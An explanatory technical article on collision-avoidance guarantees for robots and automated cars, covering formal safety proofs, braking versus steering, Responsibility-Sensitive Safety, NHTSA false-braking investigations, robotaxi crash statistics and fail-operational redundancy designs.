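Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking and A its greatest acceleration. The first term is the robot's own braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can come towards it while it brakes. The rest covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for ε seconds before it can respond and then has to lose the extra speed. For passive friendly safety, the formula also includes τV + V²/2b′, the distance an obstacle covers if it takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at b′.

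The proof depends on showing that whenever the robot is moving, the gap is larger than the first two terms combined. Mitsch and colleagues showed that this is true at the start and that every permitted decision, followed by up to ε seconds of movement, keeps it true, so it holds however long the robot drives. They used KeYmaera, a program for proving theorems about machines that combine software with physical motion. For passive friendly safety, they also had to prove that once the robot has stopped, the obstacle has at least one way to stop without touching it.

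The paper covers two further guarantees. Static safety applies where only the robot moves. Passive orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for obstacles it can see and requires it to be able to stop within the area it sees.

The table applies the formulas to a small indoor robot. It travels at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.05 s. The people around it move at up to 1 m/s, react within 0.5 s and can slow down at 2 m/s².

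| Guarantee | Collisions it excludes | What the designer assumes about others | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | All | They never move | 0.6 m |
| Passive safety | Those that happen while the robot is moving | A top speed | 1.7 m |
| Passive friendly safety | Also those that others would have no room to avoid after it stops | A top speed, a reaction time and a braking rate | 2.5 m |
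| Passive orientation safety | Those with visible obstacles while the robot is moving | A top speed, and that those out of sight keep clear | 1.7 m from anything visible, with 0.6 m of visible path ahead |

The paper's list of minimum distances for passive safety gives 0.61 m for this robot, but the list repeats the figures for stationary obstacles. The formula gives 1.7 m, which agrees with the speed limits Mitsch and colleagues publish alongside it.

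These guarantees can slow the robot considerably. In a corridor where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, the robot may drive at 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.77 m/s among people walking at up to 1 m/s. In a doorway with a gap of 0.25 m, the presence of walking people lowers the limit from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. The doorway limit is zero for a robot with stronger motors and brakes but a slower controller if obstacles can move at 2 m/s.

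The proofs assume that the brakes deliver at least the stated force and that the controller is never late. Mitsch and colleagues extended the passive safety proof to allow for errors in the robot's measured position and speed, and for weaker braking on slippery ground, as long as each error stays within a known limit. The model does not cover complete brake failure or a humanoid that falls over when it stops.

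A robot that never moved would pass every safety test, so they also proved that a safe robot can make progress. For example, it can cross an intersection while another vehicle crosses its path. The proof assumes the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because a vehicle parked in the middle could block the robot forever. So a robot that has stopped in a bad place may depend on others to let it leave.

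Mitsch and colleagues intuitively describe a robot as safe if no collision can happen that is its fault. Under passive orientation safety, an obstacle that hits the robot from outside its field of view is at fault. This sensibly divides responsibility between vehicles in lanes. But if a driver runs into the back of a stationary car at motorway speed, the driver and the people in the stationary car may die, whoever is to blame.

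### Stopped behind a bend

Suppose a delivery robot stops on a country lane just after a bend, where approaching drivers can see it from 25 m away. A car comes round the bend at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The driver takes 1 s to react, during which the car covers 15 m, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The braking distance is 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m, so the car needs about 34 m to stop. It has only 25 m, so it hits the robot at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h.

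The robot was passively safe the whole time. To give the driver enough room, it would have had to continue another 9 m, to where drivers coming out of the bend could see it from 34 m away. At 1.5 m/s that would take six seconds. Stopping immediately was therefore more dangerous than driving on, unless the robot had a fault that made those six seconds of driving worse.

The formula for passive friendly safety also gives 34 m, but it applies to the distance between the robot and the car and ignores the bend. If the car was 60 m away when the robot stopped, the condition was met. The car could have stopped in time, which is all the proof requires, but the driver had no reason to brake until the robot came into view. The gap protects the robot only if the driver can see the robot from at least 34 m away or has some other warning, such as a triangle, which someone would have to come and place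 before the bend.

### Relying on other people's behaviour

These guarantees cover only drivers who meet their assumptions, and the designer does not control those drivers. The 34 m in the example is enough for an attentive driver on a dry road. If the driver is looking at a phone and takes 2 s to react, the car needs 49 m to stop. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 53 m even if the driver reacts quickly.

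The designer can respond by assuming the worst, but as the doorway shows, a robot that allows for very fast obstacles may be unable to move at all, and one that allows for everything anyone might do has nowhere safe to go. Mitsch and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the robot assume a different top speed for each obstacle, so that it need not treat a pedestrian like a car, though this helps only if its sensors can tell them apart.

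Another option is to work with probabilities. Fraichard wrote that most, if not all, self-driving vehicles did so, and that their developers tested them on the road and patched the software when problems occurred. Working with probabilities suits an uncertain world, but it can only reduce the risk of a collision, not exclude one. Mitsch and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the designer sets the assumed top speed two standard deviations above the average, which turns the guarantee into a probability. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, about one vehicle in 44 would still be faster, or about nine an hour on a road with 400 cars an hour. The guarantee would not cover those nine, though few of them might hit anything.

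Fraichard prefers passive safety, which offers a weaker guarantee but assumes less about other people. It holds however inattentive they are, as long as they do not exceed the assumed top speed, and it would prevent every collision if everyone adopted it. The driver at the bend did not follow it, because the car was going too fast to stop within the 25 m the driver could see. At 44 km/h or less, it would have stopped in time. However, the designer of a delivery robot cannot make drivers slow down for bends, so this argument is better as advice to drivers than as a defence of the robot.

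A monitor can also check the assumptions while the robot is running. Mitsch and colleagues derive one from the proof with a method called ModelPlex. The monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows, for example an obstacle's speed with the assumed maximum. If they disagree, it triggers a fail-safe action such as a stop. Stopping keeps the robot from driving into anyone. But if the monitor has just detected a car that is faster than the model allows, the robot has also left too little room for other vehicles, and stopping does not create more.

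The factory formula also assumes that people move no faster than a set speed, but a worker who exceeds it is in danger only until the arm stops. The robot on the lane, however, could be hit by any car that comes round the bend until someone moves it.

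## Braking or steering to avoid a collision in traffic

A car whose brakes, steering and sensors all work can avoid a sudden obstacle by stopping before it or steering around it. Braking is like a factory robot's protective stop. At motorway speed, it needs a much longer distance than steering does, and it can cause a collision with the car behind.

### The last moment to brake or steer

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a covers v²/(2a) before it stops. If a stationary obstacle is closer than that, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. To go round the obstacle, the car has to move sideways by some distance w before reaching it. With a constant sideways acceleration s, this takes √(2w/s) seconds, during which the car travels v × √(2w/s) forward.

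Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but the distance needed to steer clear grows only in proportion to speed. Above a certain speed, a car can still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. For a car that brakes at 7 m/s², accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² and has to shift by 2 m, slightly more than its own width, the shift takes √(2 × 2 ÷ 5) = 0.89 s. The two distances are equal when v²/14 = 0.89v, which gives 12.5 m/s, or about 45 km/h.

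| Speed | Braking to a stop | Steering 2 m to the side | Steering 2 m and straightening up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 7 m | 11 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 12 m | 18 m |
| 70 km/h | 27 m | 17 m | 25 m |
| 90 km/h | 45 m | 22 m | 32 m |
| 120 km/h | 79 m | 30 m | 42 m |

At 90 km/h the car has to start braking 45 m before the obstacle, but it can wait until 22 m to steer. Slightly closer than that, it is in an inevitable collision state. These distances don't account for the time it takes to notice the obstacle. A driver who needs 1 s to react covers 25 m at this speed, which is more than the steering distance.

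Braking too late to avoid a collision still makes it less severe, an advantage the table does not show. At 90 km/h, full braking from 22 m away cuts the impact speed to about 64 km/h and halves the impact energy, while a swerve that comes too late hardly reduces the speed.

### What the simple model leaves out

Braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. If the tyres can deliver 7 m/s², steering at 5 m/s² leaves √(7² − 5²) = 4.9 m/s² for braking. At 90 km/h, a car that used both would need about 20 m, instead of 22 m with steering alone. But a car already braking at the full 7 m/s² has no grip left for steering and must ease off the brakes first. On a wet road with half the grip, the braking distance doubles while the steering distance grows by only about 40%, so above about 32 km/h steering takes less distance than braking, provided the car does not skid.

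The car also has to straighten up. After the 2 m shift it is moving sideways at 4.5 m/s, and losing that speed at the same rate carries it another 2 m, for a total of 4 m, a full lane's width. If it has only 2 m of room, it must start steering back halfway through the shift. The manoeuvre then takes 1.26 s, as shown in the last column of the table, and steering has the advantage only above about 64 km/h. Because the front wheels cannot turn instantly, *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) limits both the steering angle and how fast it can change. It makes the maximum angle depend on the car's speed and the grip of the road.

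If the obstacle is moving, the difference in speed matters more than the car's own speed. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen et al., 2023) simulated a car travelling at 25 m/s, 26 m behind another travelling at 16.7 m/s. The system calculated that braking would take 42.3 m, so it steered round the other car. But the car would need roughly that distance to stop completely. If the car in front had kept its speed, braking at 7 m/s² to match it would have used up only about 5 m of the gap. Steering was necessary only if the car in front was about to stop very abruptly.

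The most serious omission is other traffic. In the model, the space beside the car is free, but on a real road there may be a cyclist in it or a lorry coming the other way. A car that brakes stays in its own lane, where the driver behind is supposed to leave it room. A swerve also reveals the obstacle to the driver behind, who then has even less time to deal with it.

Human drivers usually brake in an emergency. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a 1994 survey of road tests, simulator studies and accident data, which found that drivers were reluctant to steer, even though steering, with or without braking, was the better way to avoid an obstacle. They steered more often at high speeds and short distances, where steering is also the better choice in the simple model.

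### When braking causes a crash

Two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with 20 m between them. The driver behind takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

If the leading car brakes at 7 m/s², it slows to 18 m/s during that second, and the gap shrinks to 16.5 m. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower stays 7 m/s (about 25 km/h) faster until it hits the leader 2.4 s later.

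If the leading car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the follower is only 3 m/s faster than the leader when it starts to brake, and it then slows more quickly. The gap never falls below 17 m.

Gentle braking lengthens the leader's stopping distance from 45 m at 7 m/s² to 104 m at 3 m/s². If a pedestrian were 45 m ahead, the leader braking at 3 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at 68 km/h, which is far worse than a knock from behind. But the leader can usually brake at a rate between these two. In this example it could brake at up to 6.3 m/s² without being hit from behind. It would then stop in 50 m, so five more metres of clear road would be enough to avoid both collisions. If the driver behind took 2 s to react, the limit would drop to about 4.1 m/s² and the leader would need 76 m to stop.

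In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues apply similar reasoning to stops after an electrical failure. They consider full braking usually safest at low speed on dry city streets, but say it can be dangerous on a wet road or on a motorway with a car close behind.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Whether the leader in this example did anything wrong depends on what duties drivers have to one another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, defined these duties mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), covers the decisions of a car without faults and formalises five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where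 visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, a car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½Aρ² + (vᵣ + Aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣ | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| A | The most the rear car may accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
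| b | The least the rear car must brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest the front car is assumed to brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming the worst case, in which it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The example gives 25 + 1 + 91 − 39 = 78 m, or about three seconds of driving. For the two cars in the earlier example, which both brake at 7 m/s² and do not speed up first, the formula gives 25 m, so the rear car, at 20 m, was 5 m too close.

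When the distance falls below d, the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time it may do anything except accelerate faster than A. It must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the distance is unsafe. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room for the required braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse.

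A similar formula gives a safe distance to the side. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and each must then respond in the direction that became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards another in the next lane, it must stop drifting, and neither has to brake. If two cars are driving towards each other, both must brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, treats this as a separate case because the two cars share the responsibility.

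The fifth rule applies when another road user fails to respond properly, such as when the drifting car keeps coming. The other car predicts the drifting car's path by assuming that it will keep its present acceleration, or keep braking until it stops. It then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision and restores a safe distance. The manoeuvre may involve braking, steering or both, but it must stay within the model's acceleration limits, and its start must respect the car's duties to everyone else. If such a manoeuvre exists, the car must carry it out. The car may therefore have to swerve, but not into the path of a cyclist in the next lane.

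In the model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the front car has no duty to make room for a tailgater. They considered what would happen if it had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind. That duty could conflict with the need to brake for a car ahead, and a computer could no longer check each pair of cars separately. So in the rear-end example, the leader would have complied with the model when it braked at 7 m/s², and the follower would still have hit it.

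### Objections and replies

The guarantee depends on numbers that nobody can know exactly. If the front car can brake harder than B, the rear car may hit it even after responding properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and want regulators to set the values, with separate values for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads. A very high B would cover nearly every car but require a very long gap. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow from 78 m to 117 m.

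Even a 78 m gap is hard to keep in dense traffic, because other drivers would keep moving into it. But a long gap also helps protect a car from being hit from behind, because the car seldom has to brake hard. With 78 m ahead of it, the car in the example needs to brake at only 4 m/s², and a driver 20 m behind who takes 2 s to react would just avoid hitting it.

Cars can also follow more closely if they can count on steering as well as braking. In *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) calculated how far apart cars must be if each can either brake or change lane. At high speeds, the required distance was up to 42% shorter than with braking alone. With braking at 2, 3 and 4 m/s², swerving began to save space at 29, 41 and 53 km/h respectively. These speeds are low partly because the braking is gentle. The distance must also allow for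 a car swerving and exposing the car behind it to an obstacle two cars ahead, so De Iaco and colleagues double the response time for that case.

They tested their swerves in simulation against a more detailed model that included tyre behaviour. At comfortable accelerations, the two models' swerve distances differed by 0.7% to 7.7%. But the safety proof holds only if there is a free lane or hard shoulder beside the car, and if cars never brake and swerve at the same time and never return to the lane they have left. Busy motorways often have no free space beside the car, so a car that had shortened its gap because it expected to be able to swerve might be unable to avoid a collision.

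*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, also notes that proper responses can be harsh on passengers and waste fuel. A car that obeys every rule can still crash, because if it is surrounded on a motorway, it cannot stop another car from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car could rule this out only by staying in the car park. They aim to prevent a car from causing accidents, a narrower goal than keeping its passengers safe.

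### Braking for nothing

Hard braking is worth the risk of a rear-end collision when a pedestrian is ahead, but not when a sensor or program has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated several cases of such unnecessary braking.

NHTSA investigated about 695,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022 after drivers reported that their cars slowed without reason while a driver-assistance system was on. The agency's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 s at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. A loss of 15 mph in 2 s is about 3.4 m/s², close to the gentle braking in the rear-end example. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in a driverless car.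 Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because it had found little danger, but it did not rule out a defect.

Other reports of false braking involve crashes and injuries. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks and 347 reports of possible false braking, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler says the trucks slowed by only about 5 mph in the vast majority of cases. A different supplier's braking system on the same models drew significantly fewer claims, so at least some of the false alarms seem avoidable. Consumer Reports (2026) describes a Hyundai recall after 376 reports of premature braking, including four rear-end crashes and four injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists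 106 complaints in another investigation. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*, that investigation concerns Honda's Insight and Passport models.

These counts cannot be turned into rates, because many drivers never complain about a problem and others complain only after reading about one. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Tesla rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press reports. The counts also leave out the crashes that the same systems prevented.

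Driverless cars have braked needlessly too. NHTSA found that hard braking by cars from the robotaxi company Zoox contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. In April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox test car. By Zoox's account, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and the motorcycle ran into the car. Braking makes a collision more likely when the threat comes from behind. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles, and NHTSA reports that the company had updated its driverless fleet by November 2024.

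### Rear-end crashes into automated cars

If automated cars often braked too hard, other drivers should run into them more often than into ordinary cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger tested this in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. They compared crashes over about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. They read the narrative of each automated-car crash and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

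In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, 40% fewer than the 22 or so times expected for human drivers over the same distance. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 65% fewer to 3% more. These figures show no sign that Waymo's braking causes more rear-end crashes, though it could have a small effect that other aspects of its driving offset. ScienceBlog's account of an overlapping study mentions a slight increase in Phoenix.

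*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all US operators. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front. For human drivers, the two were equally common. Abrupt braking could explain the difference, so Jang checked how often the cars were stationary when hit. The figure was 52% for automated cars and 65% for human drivers, and Jang found no evidence that abrupt braking was causing more of these crashes. The check is weak because a car that brakes abruptly can be hit before it stops. In the worked example above, the leader that brakes at 7 m/s² is still moving at 1.5 m/s when the follower hits it, so it would not count as stationary.

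Hard braking is most dangerous on motorways, which neither study covers. Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways in those years, and nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less.

### Evidence on automatic evasive steering

Good data on automatic steering are harder to find because a successful swerve leaves no crash to record. Companies therefore rely mainly on tests and simulations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes scenarios in which Waymo's system has to respond to a danger created by another road user. Waymo compares its system's collisions, including those likely to cause injury, with those of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes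 this simulated driver as a pioneering reference model because it can both brake and steer. A reference driver who could only brake would be easier to beat at high speed. Waymo can also make the test harder or easier by changing the simulated driver's response time.

Much of a machine's advantage may come from reacting sooner. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) simulates how human drivers gather evidence before they act. In one scenario, another vehicle drifts into the driver's lane at a shallow angle, and the driver has to steer aside because braking alone would not prevent a collision. In an intersection scenario, a version of the model that braked and steered without first accumulating evidence avoided collisions that the full model and real drivers failed to avoid. But a machine that acts on less evidence will respond to more false alarms, and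 a needless swerve can put a car into the next lane or off the road.

The crash records offer some indirect evidence that this is rare. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 77% fewer sideswipes per mile than human drivers and 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, the automated car was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In most of these crashes, then, another vehicle hit the automated car while it was stopped, so the automated car had not swerved.

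## Keeping control after a part fails

A car can brake or swerve only while its brakes, steering and computers work. Ordinary cars usually switch a faulty function off and rely on the driver. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) analyses an electric power-steering unit controlled by two small processors. If both shut down, the steering becomes heavy. If one has an undetected error, the motor may turn the wheels by itself. A driver can usually cope with heavy steering but may be unable to hold a car that is steering itself off the road, so shutting down is the better response. In a driverless car, however, nobody can take over the steering when the motor shuts down.

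Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, describes how responsibility for handling a fault shifts from the driver to the car as automation increases. At levels 1 and 2, the faulty function stops and the driver keeps driving. At level 3, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds until the driver takes over. From level 4, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, though it may drive there slowly. The car therefore needs parts that keep working after a fault, or spares that take over from failed parts.

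### How much time there is

ISO 26262 uses the term fault-tolerant time interval for the time between a fault and the hazardous event it would cause. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the system must both detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval.

When steering fails, a backup has very little time to take over. Suppose a car is taking a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 750 m at 120 km/h when its steering fails and the wheels straighten. The car drifts out of the bend with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s². If it is 1.8 m wide and in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it crosses the line after 1.1 s. If the steering instead turns the wrong way and accelerates the car sideways at 5 m/s², it crosses after 0.6 s. The backup has to take over well before then because it also needs room to stop the drift. Schorn cites an example limit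 of 0.3 s, in which the car would drift 7 cm in the first case and 22 cm in the second.

Other faults can be less urgent. A car coasts if it loses drive power, and a brake failure becomes dangerous only when the car next has to slow down, which may be immediately.

Once the backup has control, it must keep working until the car has reached a place to stop. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses 10 seconds as an example of how long that could be.

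### Two processors that check each other

The simplest way to detect a computing fault is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. In a lockstep design, two identical processor cores run the same software, one slightly behind the other. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) explains that, because of this delay, a disturbance that hits both cores at the same moment catches them at different points in the program. It should therefore cause different errors, which the comparison can detect.

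Lockstep duplicates only the cores, so power, sensors, steering and brakes may still have no backup. A lockstep pair detects a fault quickly but does not identify which core is wrong, so the safe response is for the pair to stop sending commands. This makes it fail-silent, and it cannot by itself keep a car on the road after a fault. Lockstep also misses programming errors, because both cores run the same program and make the same mistake.

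### Two channels with a switchover

The car needs a second channel to keep driving when the first stops producing output. Each channel has its own computer and, in a thorough design, its own power supply, sensors and connections to the steering and brakes. Schorn stresses that adding a second computer is usually not enough if both computers depend on the same parts and those parts have no backup.

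The computers regularly send each other a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that they are working. If the primary computer's heartbeats stop, the secondary takes over. Schorn built a prototype from two automotive computers that exchanged heartbeats every 10 milliseconds and switched after two failed to arrive. When the primary's power was disconnected, 60 milliseconds passed between its last output and the secondary's first. Schorn had calculated that the switch would take between 51.5 and 71.4 milliseconds, depending on when the fault occurred. At 120 km/h a car travels 2 m in 60 milliseconds, and the delay is well within the 0.3 s limit. The prototype sent random numbers instead of steering commands, so the test did not show whether a car would stay on course.

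A spare computer that runs all the time can take over quickly, but it uses energy and wears out. One that is switched off has to start up first. A compromise is to keep the spare on standby and regularly send it a copy of the main computer's data. The spare can also be a smaller "limp-home" computer that can only bring the car to a stop. In that design, the steering and brakes follow the main computer as long as its commands arrive, and otherwise follow the spare.

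Switching logic still has to select which channel controls the car. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) therefore requires this logic to meet ISO 26262's strictest integrity level and to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

A faulty computer that keeps sending heartbeats is harder to deal with. In Schorn's reliability model, each channel has a permanent fault once in a million hours and a temporary one, which a restart can clear, once in 10,000 hours, and the diagnostics catch 90% of faults. A single channel would last about 9,900 hours on average. The pair lasts about 46,000 hours if restarts average an hour, and making them ten times faster adds only 27 hours. Faults that the diagnostics miss cause about nine in ten of the pair's failures, so better fault detection would help far more than faster restarts.

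### Two-out-of-three voting

In a three-channel system, three computers do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them agree on. The system can therefore outvote a faulty computer without first diagnosing the fault, and the car or aircraft doesn't have to wait for a switchover.

Aircraft designers adopted this approach long before driverless cars needed it. According to Schorn, the Boeing 777 has triple redundancy in its flight computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths, and the redundant versions deliberately differ from one another. This redundancy also means airlines don't have to replace a faulty unit immediately. An airliner may be hours from a runway, but a car can usually reach a safe state sooner, so Schorn considers it enough for a car to survive one fault. Carmakers, under more pressure to save money, tend to use two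 channels.

Voting fails if two of the three computers are wrong or if the voter breaks, so a single voter needs a backup. The computers also need consistent data, or they may disagree even when none has failed. Keeping their data consistent requires links between them, which make them less independent.

Voting can also reduce false alarms from sensors, which cause the needless braking described earlier. Suppose each of three sensors independently reports a nonexistent object in one check out of 1,000 and misses a real one equally often. If any one sensor could trigger the brakes, there would be about three false alarms in 1,000 checks. If at least two have to agree, false alarms and misses each occur about three times in a million checks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes a majority vote in which the car switches to a fallback path when at least two sensor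 channels indicate danger. BMW's level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, has a slightly more complicated design. Under the framework, developers still can't relax the integrity requirements for each channel, because uncertainties within the channels remain. Fog, for example, could mislead two sensors at once.

### Faults that hit both channels

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and the car needs 30 s to get out of traffic after the first failure. One of the two channels fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The probability that the other fails in the next 30 s (1/120 of an hour) is 10⁻⁵ ÷ 120, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which both channels fail before the car is out of traffic, about 2 in 10¹² per hour.

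If 2% of each channel's faults hit both channels at once, these shared faults would occur at a rate of 0.02 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁷, per hour, about 120,000 times as often as independent double failures. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would have two or three shared faults a year, but an independent double failure only once in more than 40,000 years. Getting out of traffic in 15 s instead of 30 s would halve the rate of independent double failures without changing the rate of shared faults.

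The 2% is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Schorn's model uses a shared failure rate of 1 in 10⁷ per hour, half the rate in this example. To meet the target Schorn gives, an average of at least a billion hours between failures, no more than one fault in 10,000 could affect both channels.

The calculation also makes two assumptions that may not hold: that the diagnostics catch every fault, and that the spare works when the first channel fails. If the diagnostics caught only 90% of faults, as in Schorn's model, undetected faults in the active channel would occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times as often as shared ones. Shared faults are more common than undetected ones only if the diagnostics catch more than 98% of faults. If the car checks the spare only once every ten hours, the active channel will fail with the spare already broken at a rate of about 5 ×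 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. This is 300 times the independent double failure rate, but still far below the rate of shared faults.

Engineers can find shared causes of failure by dividing the car into fault-containment regions. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) defines such a region as a set of subsystems that share a resource and can be affected by a single fault. Two computers that run from one battery belong to the same region, even if their software is different. *Centralization potential* notes a similar drawback of putting many functions on one central computer, which shortens delays but creates a single point of failure.

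Separate batteries and cables remove some shared causes of failure. Different designs reduce the risk from others, such as a flaw in one type of chip. Schorn describes a case study that used a different make of processor in each channel, and recommends different operating systems as well. Different teams can also write separate programs from the same specification, but an error in the specification could still end up in all of them.

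### What driverless cars duplicate

Robotaxi companies describe their backups in general terms. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the company's computing system to two independent engines. Both halves normally run the full workload together, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. Waymo's website describes a narrower role for the second computer, which brings the car to a safe stop if the primary fails. Axios' *The robotaxi era will require a rethinking of vehicle safety* (2021) reports that Zoox's car can run on one of its two batteries or one of its two motors. The trade publication EVMagz adds that after a battery or power-converter failure, the car can pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors.

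| Function | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Second computer, always running | Not described |
| Power | Independent sources for each critical driving system | Two batteries |
| Steering | Second motor with its own controllers and power supply | Redundant system |
| Braking | Complete second system | Redundant system using more than one technology |
| Sensing | Two motion-sensing units, plus separate collision-avoidance systems | Sensors with overlapping fields of view |
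| Remote connection | Not described | Three cellular modems |

Waymo's two motion-sensing units check each other, and either can take over if the other is faulty. As with lockstep, a disagreement alone would not show which unit is wrong, so the car needs another way to tell, such as a self-test or a comparison with the speed of the wheels. None of these descriptions gives failure rates or the share of faults that could affect both the main system and its backup, so readers cannot judge how independent the backups are.

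A car can sometimes keep using a damaged part. In *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023) simulated a car that has to reach the hard shoulder after a power-steering failure. A monitor locates the fault and estimates how severe it is, and the controller uses the estimate to adjust its steering commands. They assumed that the monitor had already measured the fault correctly and that the fault would not get worse.

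### A stop that needs no electricity

Lightning or an electromagnetic pulse could disable all of a car's electronics at once, including the spares. Beyerer and colleagues therefore built a braking system that needs no electricity after the failure. A cylinder stores hydraulic fluid under pressure behind a valve. While the electronics work, a regular signal keeps this valve shut. When the signal stops, the valve opens and the fluid applies the brakes. A second valve controls how hard the car brakes. It needs power to move, so it keeps the setting it had when the power failed. In the full design, a light lock also holds the steering wheel at its current angle, so the car follows a predictable curve.

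After the failure the car can't see or change anything, so its planning software has to prepare the stop in advance. In the method described in *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020), the software chooses a braking rate between 1 and 9 m/s² every 0.25 s, on the assumption that the electronics will fail before the next choice. If they don't, the brakes stay off and the software chooses again.

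The software cannot predict exactly when a failure will happen. At 25 m/s the car covers about 6 m in 0.25 s, so each braking rate leads to a range of possible stopping places. The regulating valve also takes up to 0.08 s to move, and if the power fails during that time, it sticks partway. For each possible setting, the software adds up the predicted risk over the next 10 s for all the stops that could result, then chooses the setting with the lowest total.

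Duerr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that has another car close behind it and a road crossing its path ahead. It must brake gently enough not to be hit from behind but hard enough not to roll into the road. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 10 m apart, and the road begins 40 m ahead of the leading car. If the electronics fail when the leading car has 36 m left, it must brake at 3.1 m/s² or more to stop in time. If the driver behind takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the leading car must not brake harder than about 5.3 m/s². Any brake setting between these limits avoids both outcomes. If the cars drive on at the same speed for another second before the failure, the lower limit also rises to about 5.3 m/s², leaving almost no range of safe settings.

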